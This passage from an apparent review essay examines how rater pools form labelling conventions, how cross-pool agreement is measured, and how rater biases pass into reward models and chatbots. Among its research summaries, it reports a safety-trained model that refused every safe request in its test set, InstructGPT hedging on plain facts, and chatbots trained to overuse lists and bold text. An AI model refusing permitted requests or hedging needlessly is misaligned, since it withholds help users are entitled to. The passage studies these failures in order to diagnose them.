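On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly with these raters. The comparison isn't exact, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered the posts by topic and summary length, so copying may have had to compete with better human-written summaries. Still, a universal preference for copying is unlikely to explain the earlier results. Conditions in the first project probably encouraged raters to judge summaries by how closely they matched the source. If most of the pool did this, it would be an in-group convention under the definition used here, even if nobody had taught it to anyone else.

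### Hotline numbers and blanket refusals

The suicide-hotline labels come from a later OpenAI safety project. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some raters ranked replies to requests about self-harm higher if they gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers give this as an example of what can happen when instructions are too vague and raters fall back on personal biases.

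Their description fits a preference raters already had better than a convention, since only "some" raters shared it. People who often see the number in American articles may think that any responsible answer should include it. But the raters may also have guessed that an American company would want an American number. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) note in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a review of the ethics of crowdsourced labelling, that when something is ambiguous, workers tend to judge it as they think the client would, often knowing little about the client's goals.

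The raters' nationalities would help distinguish these explanations. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 17% were American, 22% were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. If the safety project had a similar mix, many of its raters would have had little personal reason to think of a US number, which would make a guess about the client more plausible. The labels the safety raters gave before receiving any feedback would be even better evidence.

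The same project produced a model that refused every safe request in its test set, although the raters may have scored every reply correctly. They scored four replies to each request from 1 to 7. A short, polite refusal of a dangerous request earned a 7, while a refusal of a safe request should have scored low. But only a third of the safe requests had a refusal to score, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, this imbalance made refusing score almost as well as helping.

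A shortage of one kind of example caused that model's behavior, though anyone testing it from outside might have concluded that its raters considered every request dangerous. Mu and colleagues fixed the shortage by replacing one of the weaker replies to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

Part of the problem was the word "diverse". The researchers had asked raters to collect diverse replies but hadn't specified how many safe requests needed a refusal. They later had to explain what they meant and give concrete examples. They were using the word in a special sense, while the raters had probably understood it in its ordinary one.

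Mu and colleagues describe auditing a sample of labels every week as part of collecting good data, and adding instructions whenever an audit reveals a gap. They still discovered the shortage of refusals only after training a chatbot on the data. Delays like this were one reason they proposed having a language model score replies against explicit rules.

### Close supervision and light instructions

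Ziegler and colleagues reported "a mismatch" between the quality they wanted their model to learn and what their raters actually judged. To avoid repeating it, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and monitored how often raters agreed with the researchers. They also collected labels in large batches instead of continuously during training.

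| Task | Raters agreed with researchers | Researchers agreed with each other | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: choosing the most positive text | 38% | about 60% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues: Reddit summaries | 46% | about 60% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: summaries | 77% | 73% | 50% |

The chance levels differ because raters chose among four texts in the first project and between two in the second. After correction for chance, assuming every option is equally likely, agreement between raters and researchers on summaries rises from about 0.28 in the first project to 0.54 in the second, while agreement among the researchers hardly changes (0.47 and 0.46). The second project's raters agreed with the researchers at least as well as the researchers agreed with each other. Closer contact probably contributed to the higher agreement, but the posts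 and the format of the task had also changed.

The researchers in the second project wanted to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. This is Coyne's extension model, under which the higher agreement counts as success. That agreement doesn't show that people outside the project would have judged the summaries the same way.

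Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that raters of summaries have to make an "arbitrary decision" about how much brevity to give up for coverage. Their models learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries. Raters who cared more about brevity could have produced equally reliable labels and a model that wrote shorter summaries.

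A few of OpenAI's written rules were arbitrary. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters followed guidelines to prefer summaries in the present tense, although the past tense would often have worked just as well. A second rater often gave detailed feedback on finished work, and the first could respond. Such feedback can spread habits from one rater to another, but the chance to respond also lets raters challenge those habits.

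Before labeling began, the InstructGPT researchers screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text and rank outputs. They looked for at least 75% agreement with their own answers, though they didn't apply the cutoff strictly. People who used "sensitive" differently from the researchers were therefore less likely to become labelers. In the survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions had made clear what they were supposed to do, but raters who had adopted a convention would also find the instructions clear.

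Anthropic's raters in 2022 mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so they were less likely to merely repeat the researchers' usage. But raters with little supervision can still drift from a sensible reading, as the copying summaries show, because they may all take the same shortcut.

### Audits and reviews in 2026

Some recent projects check raters' reasons as well as their verdicts. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked 599 people to compare messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf. Raters marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better message and explained their choice in at least 12 words. A language model scored every explanation and flagged those that were vague, considered only style, discussed only one message or cited something that wasn't there. The researchers reviewed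 raters with many flags by hand and removed all labels from those whose problems they confirmed.

The language model had instructions to check the quality of each rater's work, not to decide which message was better. In principle, this lets a rater hold an unusual view as long as they argue for it well. It would also allow judgments based on a convention within the pool. A rater could write "Message B reveals the dose of her medicine and message A does not", which is specific and may be accurate, even if nobody outside the pool would mind the disclosure. People can also learn to phrase a decision in approved terms after reaching it in some other way, as Lumley found with essay raters.

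Each person could rate only six items, so there was little time for conventions to form through repeated correction. The interface influenced raters more directly, by telling them to put privacy first and warning them if they preferred a message that they had marked as the only one with a leak. They could dismiss the warning, but their agreement on the better message (a kappa of 0.61) may partly reflect the privacy-first rule. To avoid the kind of anchoring found in grammar labelling, the interface showed an AI-written comparison of the two messages only after raters had submitted their first judgment, which they could then revise.

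Agreement about omissions was much lower, with a kappa of 0.12, although raters gave the same verdict 75.8% of the time. They marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, so two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time. The raters couldn't see the full record of what the agent had read. As Tamber and colleagues explain, they largely judged omissions by what the other message included. In practice, "omits relevant information" came to mean "lacks a useful detail that the other message has". If both messages left out the same important fact, raters had little chance of noticing.

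In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concentrated on disagreements instead. Their raters, six graduate students in computer science, watched recordings of AI agents using computers and decided whether each agent had completed its task. The researchers chose a strict definition of success. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Mondays, and the agent correctly answers "no" without obtaining or verifying the answer on the computer. The user might be satisfied, but the raters had to mark the run as a failure.

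Three raters independently judged each of 1,128 runs and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and those verdicts became final. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 runs together and decided each one by discussion, not by majority vote. The researchers discarded 109 runs that still had quality problems.

This procedure has experts review the cases that raters find difficult, but it can't catch a mistake that all three raters share. In a later check of 373 runs, chosen as candidates for a more difficult test, the reviewers corrected 18 verdicts that were simply wrong. At least 91 of the 373 runs had unanimous verdicts, since raters had disagreed on only 282 runs in total. To find out how often unanimous raters were wrong, the researchers would need to review a random sample of unanimous verdicts. The reviewers should include people from outside the project,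 because senior colleagues may share the raters' conventions.

### Missing records

Díaz and colleagues proposed that developers document how they define a task, choose raters and check the resulting data. This would make it easier to distinguish intended definitions from accidental ones. To trace how a convention developed, researchers would also need dated versions of the guidelines, the corrections reviewers sent and the labels of raters who quit or were removed. Even relatively open projects omit some of these records. Tamber and colleagues published the full prompt for their audit, but their final dataset excludes the labels of the raters they removed.

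The OpenAI accounts cover projects published between 2019 and 2024, so they don't show how the company manages raters now. PrivacyAlign and OSReward are more recent, but they are research datasets and don't show how the companies behind the leading chatbots instruct and correct their raters. None of these accounts connects a particular correction to a later change in the pool's labels. A record of that link could show whether raters favoured the hotline numbers from the first day or only after a reviewer had approved one.

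## Comparing different rater pools on the same items

Researchers can look for the effects of a pool's rules by giving the same items to a second pool, even without a record of how the rules developed. Raters who never learned a rule will disagree with the first pool on exactly the items the rule covers, even if its members agree perfectly with each other.

Suppose two pools of raters label the same 100 answers, of which 20 are harmful in the ordinary sense, 20 name a correct dose and 60 are harmless. Everyone in pool A marks the harmful answers and the dose answers as harmful, while everyone in pool B marks only the harmful ones. Cohen's kappa is 1 between any two raters in the same pool, yet the pools disagree on a fifth of the answers.

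### Cross-kappa

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended Cohen's kappa to comparisons of this kind. Their measure, cross-kappa, uses only pairs of ratings in which one rating comes from each pool:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is how often two such ratings of the same item differ. The expected disagreement is how often they would differ if the items were paired at random. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.20. Pool A marks 40% of answers as harmful and pool B marks 20%, so the expected disagreement is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Cross-kappa is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.44, or about 0.55.

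A low cross-kappa doesn't necessarily mean that two pools have different standards. If the items are hard and raters often disagree with their own colleagues, they will disagree with strangers too. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the agreement inside the pools:

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement in pool A × agreement in pool B)

This normalization is adapted from a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between two noisy measurements. If both pools have an internal agreement of 0.7 and a cross-kappa of 0.35, the normalized value is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Raters agree much more with their own pool than with the other, which is a sign of separate standards. If both pools instead have an internal agreement of 0.4 and an only slightly higher cross-kappa of 0.40, the normalized value is 1.0. Those raters are noisy, but they agree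 with the other pool as much as with their own, so the two pools seem to share a standard.

Cross-kappa is symmetrical, so it can't show which pool has the unusual reading. It also misses any convention that both pools share, and a convention that affects few items hardly changes it. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 200 are harmful in the ordinary sense and 20 others name a correct dose. If the two pools disagree about all 20 and agree on the rest, their cross-kappa is still 0.94. A team that suspects a particular convention has to look separately at the items it affects.

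### Faces judged in three cities

Wong and colleagues applied the measure to videos of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and form, which listed 30 expressions and an "unsure" option. At most two people from each city rated each video. They filled in 127,078 forms covering 38,499 videos. Each form had 31 yes-or-no answers, so the dataset contains nearly four million judgments.

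| Label | Cities | Agreement in each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Unsure | Kuala Lumpur, Budapest | 0.78, 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest recognised sadness in the same faces. They found awe difficult, and a project that required high agreement would probably have discarded those labels, but much of the limited agreement within each city was shared by both. Raters in Mexico City agreed with one another fairly well about contentment, and raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed even better, so either city's figures would have looked acceptable alone. But agreement between the two cities was no higher than chance.

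More generally, Kuala Lumpur's raters differ most from the other two pools. Normalized cross-kappa is below 0.5 on 8 of the 31 labels between Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City, on 16 between Kuala Lumpur and Budapest, and on only one between Mexico City and Budapest. Kuala Lumpur also had the highest internal agreement on all 31 labels. For contemplation, it was 0.75, compared with 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest.

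Wong and colleagues recommend comparing a crowd with a small group of trusted raters, and warn that much higher agreement in the crowd may indicate collusion or oversimplified guidelines. None of the three cities had a trusted group, so nobody can tell whether that warning applies to Kuala Lumpur. Its raters were close to those in the other cities on anger and sadness. But their use of "unsure" is suggestive, because raters choose it when they give up on a face, and a local trainer or a local habit of politeness could easily influence when they do that.

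Some of the normalized figures are unreliable. For shame, the figure comparing Mexico City and Budapest is 2.15, though a correlation cannot exceed 1. It is this high because agreement on shame within Mexico City was only 0.02, and dividing by a number near zero inflates any error. Wong and colleagues had not yet worked out confidence intervals for the measure.

### Groups within a single pool

The same comparison works for groups of people inside one pool. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone outside the group. They call the result the group association index:

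index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. In the two examples above, the index would be 0.7/0.35 = 2 and 0.4/0.4 = 1. To see whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times, recalculate the index each time, and count how often the result is as extreme as the real one.

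They applied this index to ratings from 104 Americans who had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. A conversation counted as unsafe if the rater found any of 16 kinds of problem in it. Neither gender nor age alone made a clear difference. Among combinations of race and gender, white men had the highest index, 1.26, with an internal agreement of 0.22 and an agreement with others of 0.17. They were alike mainly in their leniency, choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women had the lowest index, 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Each of these groups had only nine people, and agreement was low everywhere.

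If the nine lenient men had been a project's only raters, their leniency would have become its standard of safety, though as far as the data show, nobody had taught them to be lenient. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their index can't separate perspectives worth keeping from disagreements with more mundane causes, such as a lack of training in one pool.

### Isolating what raters learn on the job

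People in different cities or demographic groups differ before any project hires them, so these comparisons can't isolate conventions that raters learn at work. A better design would draw everyone from one population and vary only their experience and their calibration. A project could randomly divide one batch of applicants into four groups:

| | With calibration | Without calibration |
|---|---|---|
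| Experienced | Six weeks of rating with reviewers, gold items and group training | Six weeks of rating with the written guidelines only |
| New | A short calibration course and no project work | The written guidelines only |

All four groups would then judge the same test answers, with no reviewer checking their work and no pay at stake. If both calibrated groups differed from both uncalibrated ones, the training itself would be the likely cause. If both experienced groups differed from both new ones, raters had probably found a rule of thumb through practice, as the raters who preferred copied summaries may have done. If only the experienced, calibrated group differed from the rest, that would suggest weeks of correction had caused the difference.

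The people who quit or were dismissed would have to take the test too. Otherwise the experienced groups would include only raters who stayed, and it would look as if raters had changed their minds when in fact the dissenters had left. The test should also separate items that the guidelines settle from items they leave open, because a difference between groups on the settled items may be what the developer wanted.

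Two groups drawn from the same population will never match perfectly, so the experiment needs a baseline. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) proposes repeating a rating task under both similar and changed conditions, and applies this to nine datasets. In this experiment, a second group of new, uncalibrated raters would show how much two groups differ when nothing has changed. To find out how many raters each item needs, Inel and colleagues repeatedly draw random subsets of raters and look for the smallest number at which the agreement score stays stable across draws.

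*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) compares how different groups rate arguments. It calculates how well a model that had perfectly learned one group's labels would predict another's. The experts and novices working in-house had similar education and jobs and differed mainly in expertise. On one dataset, predictions between experts and crowd workers kept the general trend, but those to or from novices were effectively random. However, expertise was not randomly assigned, and even the experts agreed little with one another, so noise may account for much of the gap.

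### Trained experts and untrained crowds

An "expert" in these comparisons is often someone trained in the project's own rules. For *MetaHarm* (2025), which sorted 19,422 YouTube videos into harmful and harmless, the domain experts were ten students of communication and digital media who had studied the researchers' taxonomy of harms. Most videos got only one expert label, so researchers can measure how much the experts agreed with each other only on the 11% that several experts labelled. The normalized cross-kappa requires this measurement.

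In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) compared professionals trained in safety policy with 630 diverse raters, recruited in balanced numbers by age, gender and ethnicity. Five professionals and an average of 32 diverse raters judged each of about 1,000 AI-generated images, which came from a public contest to get unsafe pictures out of safe-looking prompts. For a quarter of the images, most of the professionals chose "safe" while the diverse raters' verdict was "unsafe".

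Most of the difference concerned stereotypes and bias. With violent images, the difference was sometimes reversed, and the professionals objected to pictures that the others accepted. In an earlier study of chatbot conversations, the expert labels were stricter than the crowd's. So training in a policy doesn't consistently make people stricter or more lenient, and a single correction for strictness would not make the two pools' ratings agree.

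The figure of a quarter probably overstates the gap for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which the professionals had disagreed among themselves. Some of the disagreement between the two groups may also come from a difference in method. The professionals gave one verdict, while the diverse raters were asked both how harmful the image was to them and how harmful other people would find it, and the researchers used the higher answer.

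Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the policy has gaps. If so, the professionals were applying a written definition of "unsafe", and the policy needs correcting. But they might also have developed a habit of letting stereotypes pass. Giving the same written policy to people who had never worked with the professionals would help distinguish these explanations. If the newcomers agreed with the professionals, the cause would be the policy's text, and if they agreed with the crowd, it would probably be the professionals' training.

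Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the same ratings to test whether a higher score from a group indicates a more serious problem. If it does, images that the group scores 3 should be unsafe more often than those it scores 2. Because no one can observe seriousness directly, the researchers tried two references. One was the professionals' guideline-based verdicts, and the other was the judgment of the crowd, excluding the group being tested.

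Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters gave higher scores that were the least reliable guide to what the professionals called unsafe, although they separated safe from unsafe about as well as any other group. Groups of Black raters matched the crowd least well, both on the broad distinction between safe and unsafe and on the finer steps. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may collectively miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the guidelines may have covered them.

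The same raters can therefore look good when checked against gold items written from the guidelines and bad when checked against their colleagues' answers, or the reverse. Mishra and colleagues oppose using their measure to exclude any group. They propose choosing the most responsive raters from every group instead, which would keep the pool demographically diverse. If the guidelines are the reference, though, this method picks out the people in each group who already read "unsafe" the way the guidelines do, so a project could end up with raters of every background who all share one convention.

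### Predicting other people's answers

Asking raters how members of another group would answer is cheaper than hiring a second pool. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats such a prediction as a statistical estimate of that group's average judgment, which the rater has to infer from incomplete experience.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) examined how well Americans predict what offends people of other political affiliations. Raters judged comments from a set of 2,338 posted on the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They said whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people of a different political affiliation. The researchers then compared each group's most common prediction with the other group's most common answer, and measured agreement beyond chance. Independents predicted Republicans' answers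 better than Democrats did (0.35 against 0.25), and predicted Democrats' answers slightly better than Republicans did (0.35 against 0.33).

When Democrats predicted what would offend Republicans, they agreed more with one another (0.17) than with Republicans' actual answers (0.13). The difference is small enough to be chance, but it illustrates a risk of relying on predictions, because people can share mistaken beliefs about an outside group.

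Raters may also overestimate how harmful other people will find an item. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, every demographic group thought other people would find the images more harmful than they did. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters gave an average of about 0.96 for harm to themselves and 1.28 for harm to others. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that the size of this gap differed significantly between men and women. If raters took "others" to mean people like the rest of the pool, they were overestimating one another's sensitivity. They may instead have been thinking of the most sensitive person who might see the image. In either case, raters who judge on behalf of an imagined public can produce labels stricter than their own opinions.

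Within a rater pool, raters' predictions of how outsiders would judge an item would be most useful alongside their own verdicts. A rater who marks a correct dose as harmful but expects outsiders to accept it knows that the project uses "harmful" in a special sense. A rater who expects outsiders to mark it as harmful too may have forgotten that the word can be read differently. Only answers from actual outsiders can show whether that expectation is right.

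### Removing raters who disagree or contradict themselves

Project managers often respond to disagreement by removing the worst raters. Pandita and colleagues tested a scoring system called CrowdTruth, which rates people largely by how well they agree with others. When they dropped everyone who scored below 0.1, nearly all their measures of agreement rose, which did not surprise them because the score already favors raters who agree. In a second dataset, of toxic comments, the filter removed 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 independents, and agreement among the remaining Republicans rose from 0.19 to 0.31. The 12 Republicans removed may have been careless, or they may have read "toxic" differently from the rest.

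Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead checked whether individual raters were consistent. In two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale, they found people who contradicted their own earlier answers. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

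To measure this across a dataset of harm ratings, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the same rater had scored. The half of the raters with less variation within themes gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

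The 18.6% figure needs some caution because it is unclear how it follows from the counts in the paper's appendix. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The simulation still supports the broader point that the choice of raters can decide the label when only a few people vote.

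The new labels may not be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their measure also favors raters who follow a blanket convention, because it treats variation in scores within a theme as inconsistency. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about medicine looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives 10 to a question about a correct dose and 90 to a question about a lethal one looks inconsistent, despite paying closer attention to harm. Filtering on this measure could therefore remove the careful rater and keep the one with the blanket rule. This weakness may also partly explain why the consistent raters seemed harsher.

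Repeating the same item avoids that problem but still can't reveal a convention. A rater who has learned to treat doses as harmful will mark the same answer as harmful next week, even if the order and wording have changed. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters can apply their own reading every time, so both will pass a consistency check.

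They recommend interviews and a technique from educational testing called differential item functioning, which compares people from different groups who score alike overall and looks for items on which they still differ. Two raters from different pools might agree about threats, insults and dangerous instructions but disagree whenever an answer names a dose. This would identify the convention much more precisely than an overall cross-kappa, but it requires raters from a pool that doesn't share the convention.

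Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. Their most thorough programme, which involves recruiting raters from distinct populations and interviewing 10 to 20 of them, would raise the cost by at least half. A project on a small budget is likely to choose the repeats, which will identify careless raters but not the conventions that raters share.

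## Training experiments: what models learn from a pool's labels

A disagreement between two rater pools affects a chatbot only if training passes it on to the model. The first studies of what models learn from a dataset's creators used reading and reasoning tasks. The workers in those studies wrote questions or held conversations instead of judging answers, so the results apply to raters only by analogy. Experiments on reward models are more directly relevant, but each covers only part of the path from a reviewer's correction to a model's score.

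### Wording that workers took from their instructions

Crowd workers who write test questions usually get a short description of the task and a few examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 benchmarks and identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, such as "What is the name". On average, this pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the questions workers then wrote. They called this carryover from examples to questions instruction bias.

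Parmar and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that the pattern was simply the natural way to ask such questions. In a benchmark that tests common sense about time, 87.6% of the duration questions used "how long", as every example in the instructions did, although workers could have written "For how much time" or "What is the duration of". For two of the benchmarks, the usual patterns were also much less common in questions from workers who had not seen examples than in questions from workers who had.

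In five benchmarks, the workers used the pattern more often than it appeared in the instructions. In Quoref, for example, it appeared in 36% of the instructions' examples and nearly 60% of the workers' questions. A group of workers can therefore amplify a pattern in its instructions.

Parmar and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, only on questions with the pattern, then tested it on questions with and without the pattern. On average, the smaller version scored 24.5% lower on questions without it, and the larger version scored 8.3% lower. These averages exaggerate the benefit of size because only the smaller models' average includes DROP, the benchmark with the largest gap, which they ran on a different model. Without DROP, the smaller version's gap is about 16%.

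Real training sets contain questions with and without the pattern. When the models trained on both, the gaps shrank to 7.1% and 2.6%, and on DROP the model did slightly better on questions without the pattern. The bias was therefore modest under normal conditions. It was also hard to notice, because the same workers had written the test questions, and 62% of those had the pattern too.

*Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) traces the word "like" through a dataset of conversations about films, in which trained assistants interviewed users while posing as a computer program. The assistants' guidelines were 324 words long, and 20 were forms of "like". The assistants used "like" in their first turn in 72% of conversations, and when they did, 58% of users also used it in their first reply. The assistants had probably picked up the word from the guidelines, and the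 users picked it up from the assistants.

Hansen and Søgaard then trained BERT, another language model from Google, to recognise statements about which films people preferred. It scored 79.1 on conversations from the same dataset. When they replaced "like" with "am out of this world passionate about", the score fell to 73.8, although the new phrase expresses a stronger preference. On film discussions from Reddit, the model scored 65.9. Replacing about a fifth of the "likes" in the training data with synonyms raised the score on the reworded conversations to 78.2, but the Reddit score only to 67.5. Reliance on "like", the word favoured in the guidelines, therefore seems to explain most of the loss on reworded sentences but little of the loss on Reddit, where people write differently in many other ways.

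They also studied conversations about booking cinema tickets, for which the dataset's creators had used two sets of guidelines. One listed the film, the city and the theatre in that order, and the other reversed it. The film came up before the city in 75% of conversations under the first set and 57% under the second. The reversal barely changed how often the film came up before the theatre (88% and 86%), perhaps because people have a firm habit of choosing a film before a theatre but no firm habit about the city. If raters behave similarly to the people in these conversations, guidelines and reviewers should have most influence on items where the ordinary meaning of "harmful" gives no clear answer.

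### Testing models on workers they have not seen

Individual workers also have habits of their own. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets that record who wrote each item. They withheld all the items by five minor contributors, trained BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the withheld items with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. They repeated this for five groups of contributors in each dataset. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 people, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the withheld items for every group. In the other two datasets, it was lower for about half the groups and higher for the others.

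To test whether some people write harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of each of the most prolific writers' questions into the training data. If difficulty were the explanation, a few extra examples should have made little difference. But accuracy on those writers' remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed in a third, MNLI, which has about 400,000 items from 380 people. MNLI's larger and more varied group of writers seems to have made the model less sensitive to any one person's habits.

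Geva and colleagues recommended that the test items and training items be written by different people. This exposes habits that differ between people, but not habits that everyone picked up from the same instructions, because the test writers have those too. Parmar and colleagues could detect habits that came from the instructions only because they had the instructions and knew which pattern to look for.

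### OpenAI's held-out raters

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the same sort of test on reward models. They divided the InstructGPT raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' labels and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of unseen raters. Any two raters agreed only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for a higher score. The small gap between trained-on and unseen raters is good evidence that the reward models had not merely learned individual raters' quirks.

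Testing a reward model on a held-out group of raters reveals very little about conventions. All five groups had the same instructions and could put questions to the same researchers in the shared chat room, so they may share conventions. Suppose that in a tenth of the comparisons, two answers are equally good but only one names a correct dose, and every rater rejects that one. A reward model trained on any four groups then predicts the fifth group's choices on these pairs almost perfectly, so the convention raises its score on unseen raters. If only one group has the rule and the others choose at random, a reward model trained on the others gets about half of these pairs wrong when tested on that group, which lowers its score there by about five points.

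Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of raters who contributed no training data. These raters came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test, which selected for agreement with the researchers. They also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on. This is a better test of the selection process than the five groups were. But the two models differed so much in quality that a rule affecting a few percent of comparisons would hardly have changed the result. The new raters also presumably worked from the same written instructions.

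InstructGPT's excessive hedging may have come from a rule that all its raters shared. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin would likely be destroyed. The researchers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected that raters had therefore tended to reward hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

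If the researchers were right, the raters had stretched an intended rule into a convention nobody wanted, treating hedging as humility even when the facts were plain. Unseen raters with the same instruction would have rewarded the same hedging. Confirming this would have required a second reward model, trained on labels from people who had not received the instruction. The researchers reported no such comparison and called for more study of how instructions affect labels and, through them, the model.

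### How few labels it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much a reward model changes when they deliberately add a preference to its training data. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and removed every pair that contained a bulleted list or bold text. Then they added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in that formatting, and always labelled the formatted answer as better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind. A model with no preference would pick the formatted answer about half the time.

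| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks the list | Picks the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. One busy rater could produce that many in a few days. For lists, the first hundred pairs had most of the effect, and doubling the share from 0.7% to 1.4% added only two points.

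These conditions made the preference unusually easy to learn. The answers in each added pair differed in only one respect, the label always favoured the same side, and Zhang and colleagues had deleted the ordinary pairs that might have contradicted the preference. In a real project, an answer that names a dose usually differs from the other answer in accuracy, length and tone as well, and some raters ignore the convention, so a few hundred real labels would probably have a weaker effect. The percentages also measure only how often the reward model scored the formatted answer higher, so a tiny but consistent preference could produce a high figure.

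Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to train chatbots, which then used more lists and bold text, as the theory of selection by score predicts. When the reward models scored one fixed batch of answers, training on 60,000 pairs produced about as much bias as training on 20,000. But when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, the bias continued to grow. Some of the increase had causes other than the added pairs, since even the reward model trained without them made one chatbot use both formats more often.

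This experiment isolates the last two steps, from labels to reward model and from reward model to chatbot. No rater took part, because the researchers wrote the labels themselves.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, worked with real people's choices. A reward model may predict a choice because it has learned something general, or only because that choice was in its training data. They separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorization:

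CM = TM − TG

TM (training memorization) is the average probability that reward models trained on a preference pair give to the person's actual choice. TG (testing generalization) is the same average for reward models not trained on that pair. If TM is 0.90 and TG is 0.85, CM is only 0.05, because the models could have predicted the choice from other pairs. If TM is 0.90 and TG is 0.30, CM is 0.60, because the choice goes against the pattern in the rest of the data and the models predict it correctly only by memorizing it.

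To estimate these averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. They left out all of a person's pairs together, so that a reward model could not learn that person's taste from their other choices.

They did this for two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the replies. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries. At the start of each conversation, users compared up to four replies drawn from 21 models and scored them from 1 to 100. Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, who picked the best of four replies from a single model.

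To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each reply with 84 measurements, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small neural network to predict CM from these measurements and the datasets' records about users and models. The network explained 39% of the variation in CM in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. To see which features mattered most, they used a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs.

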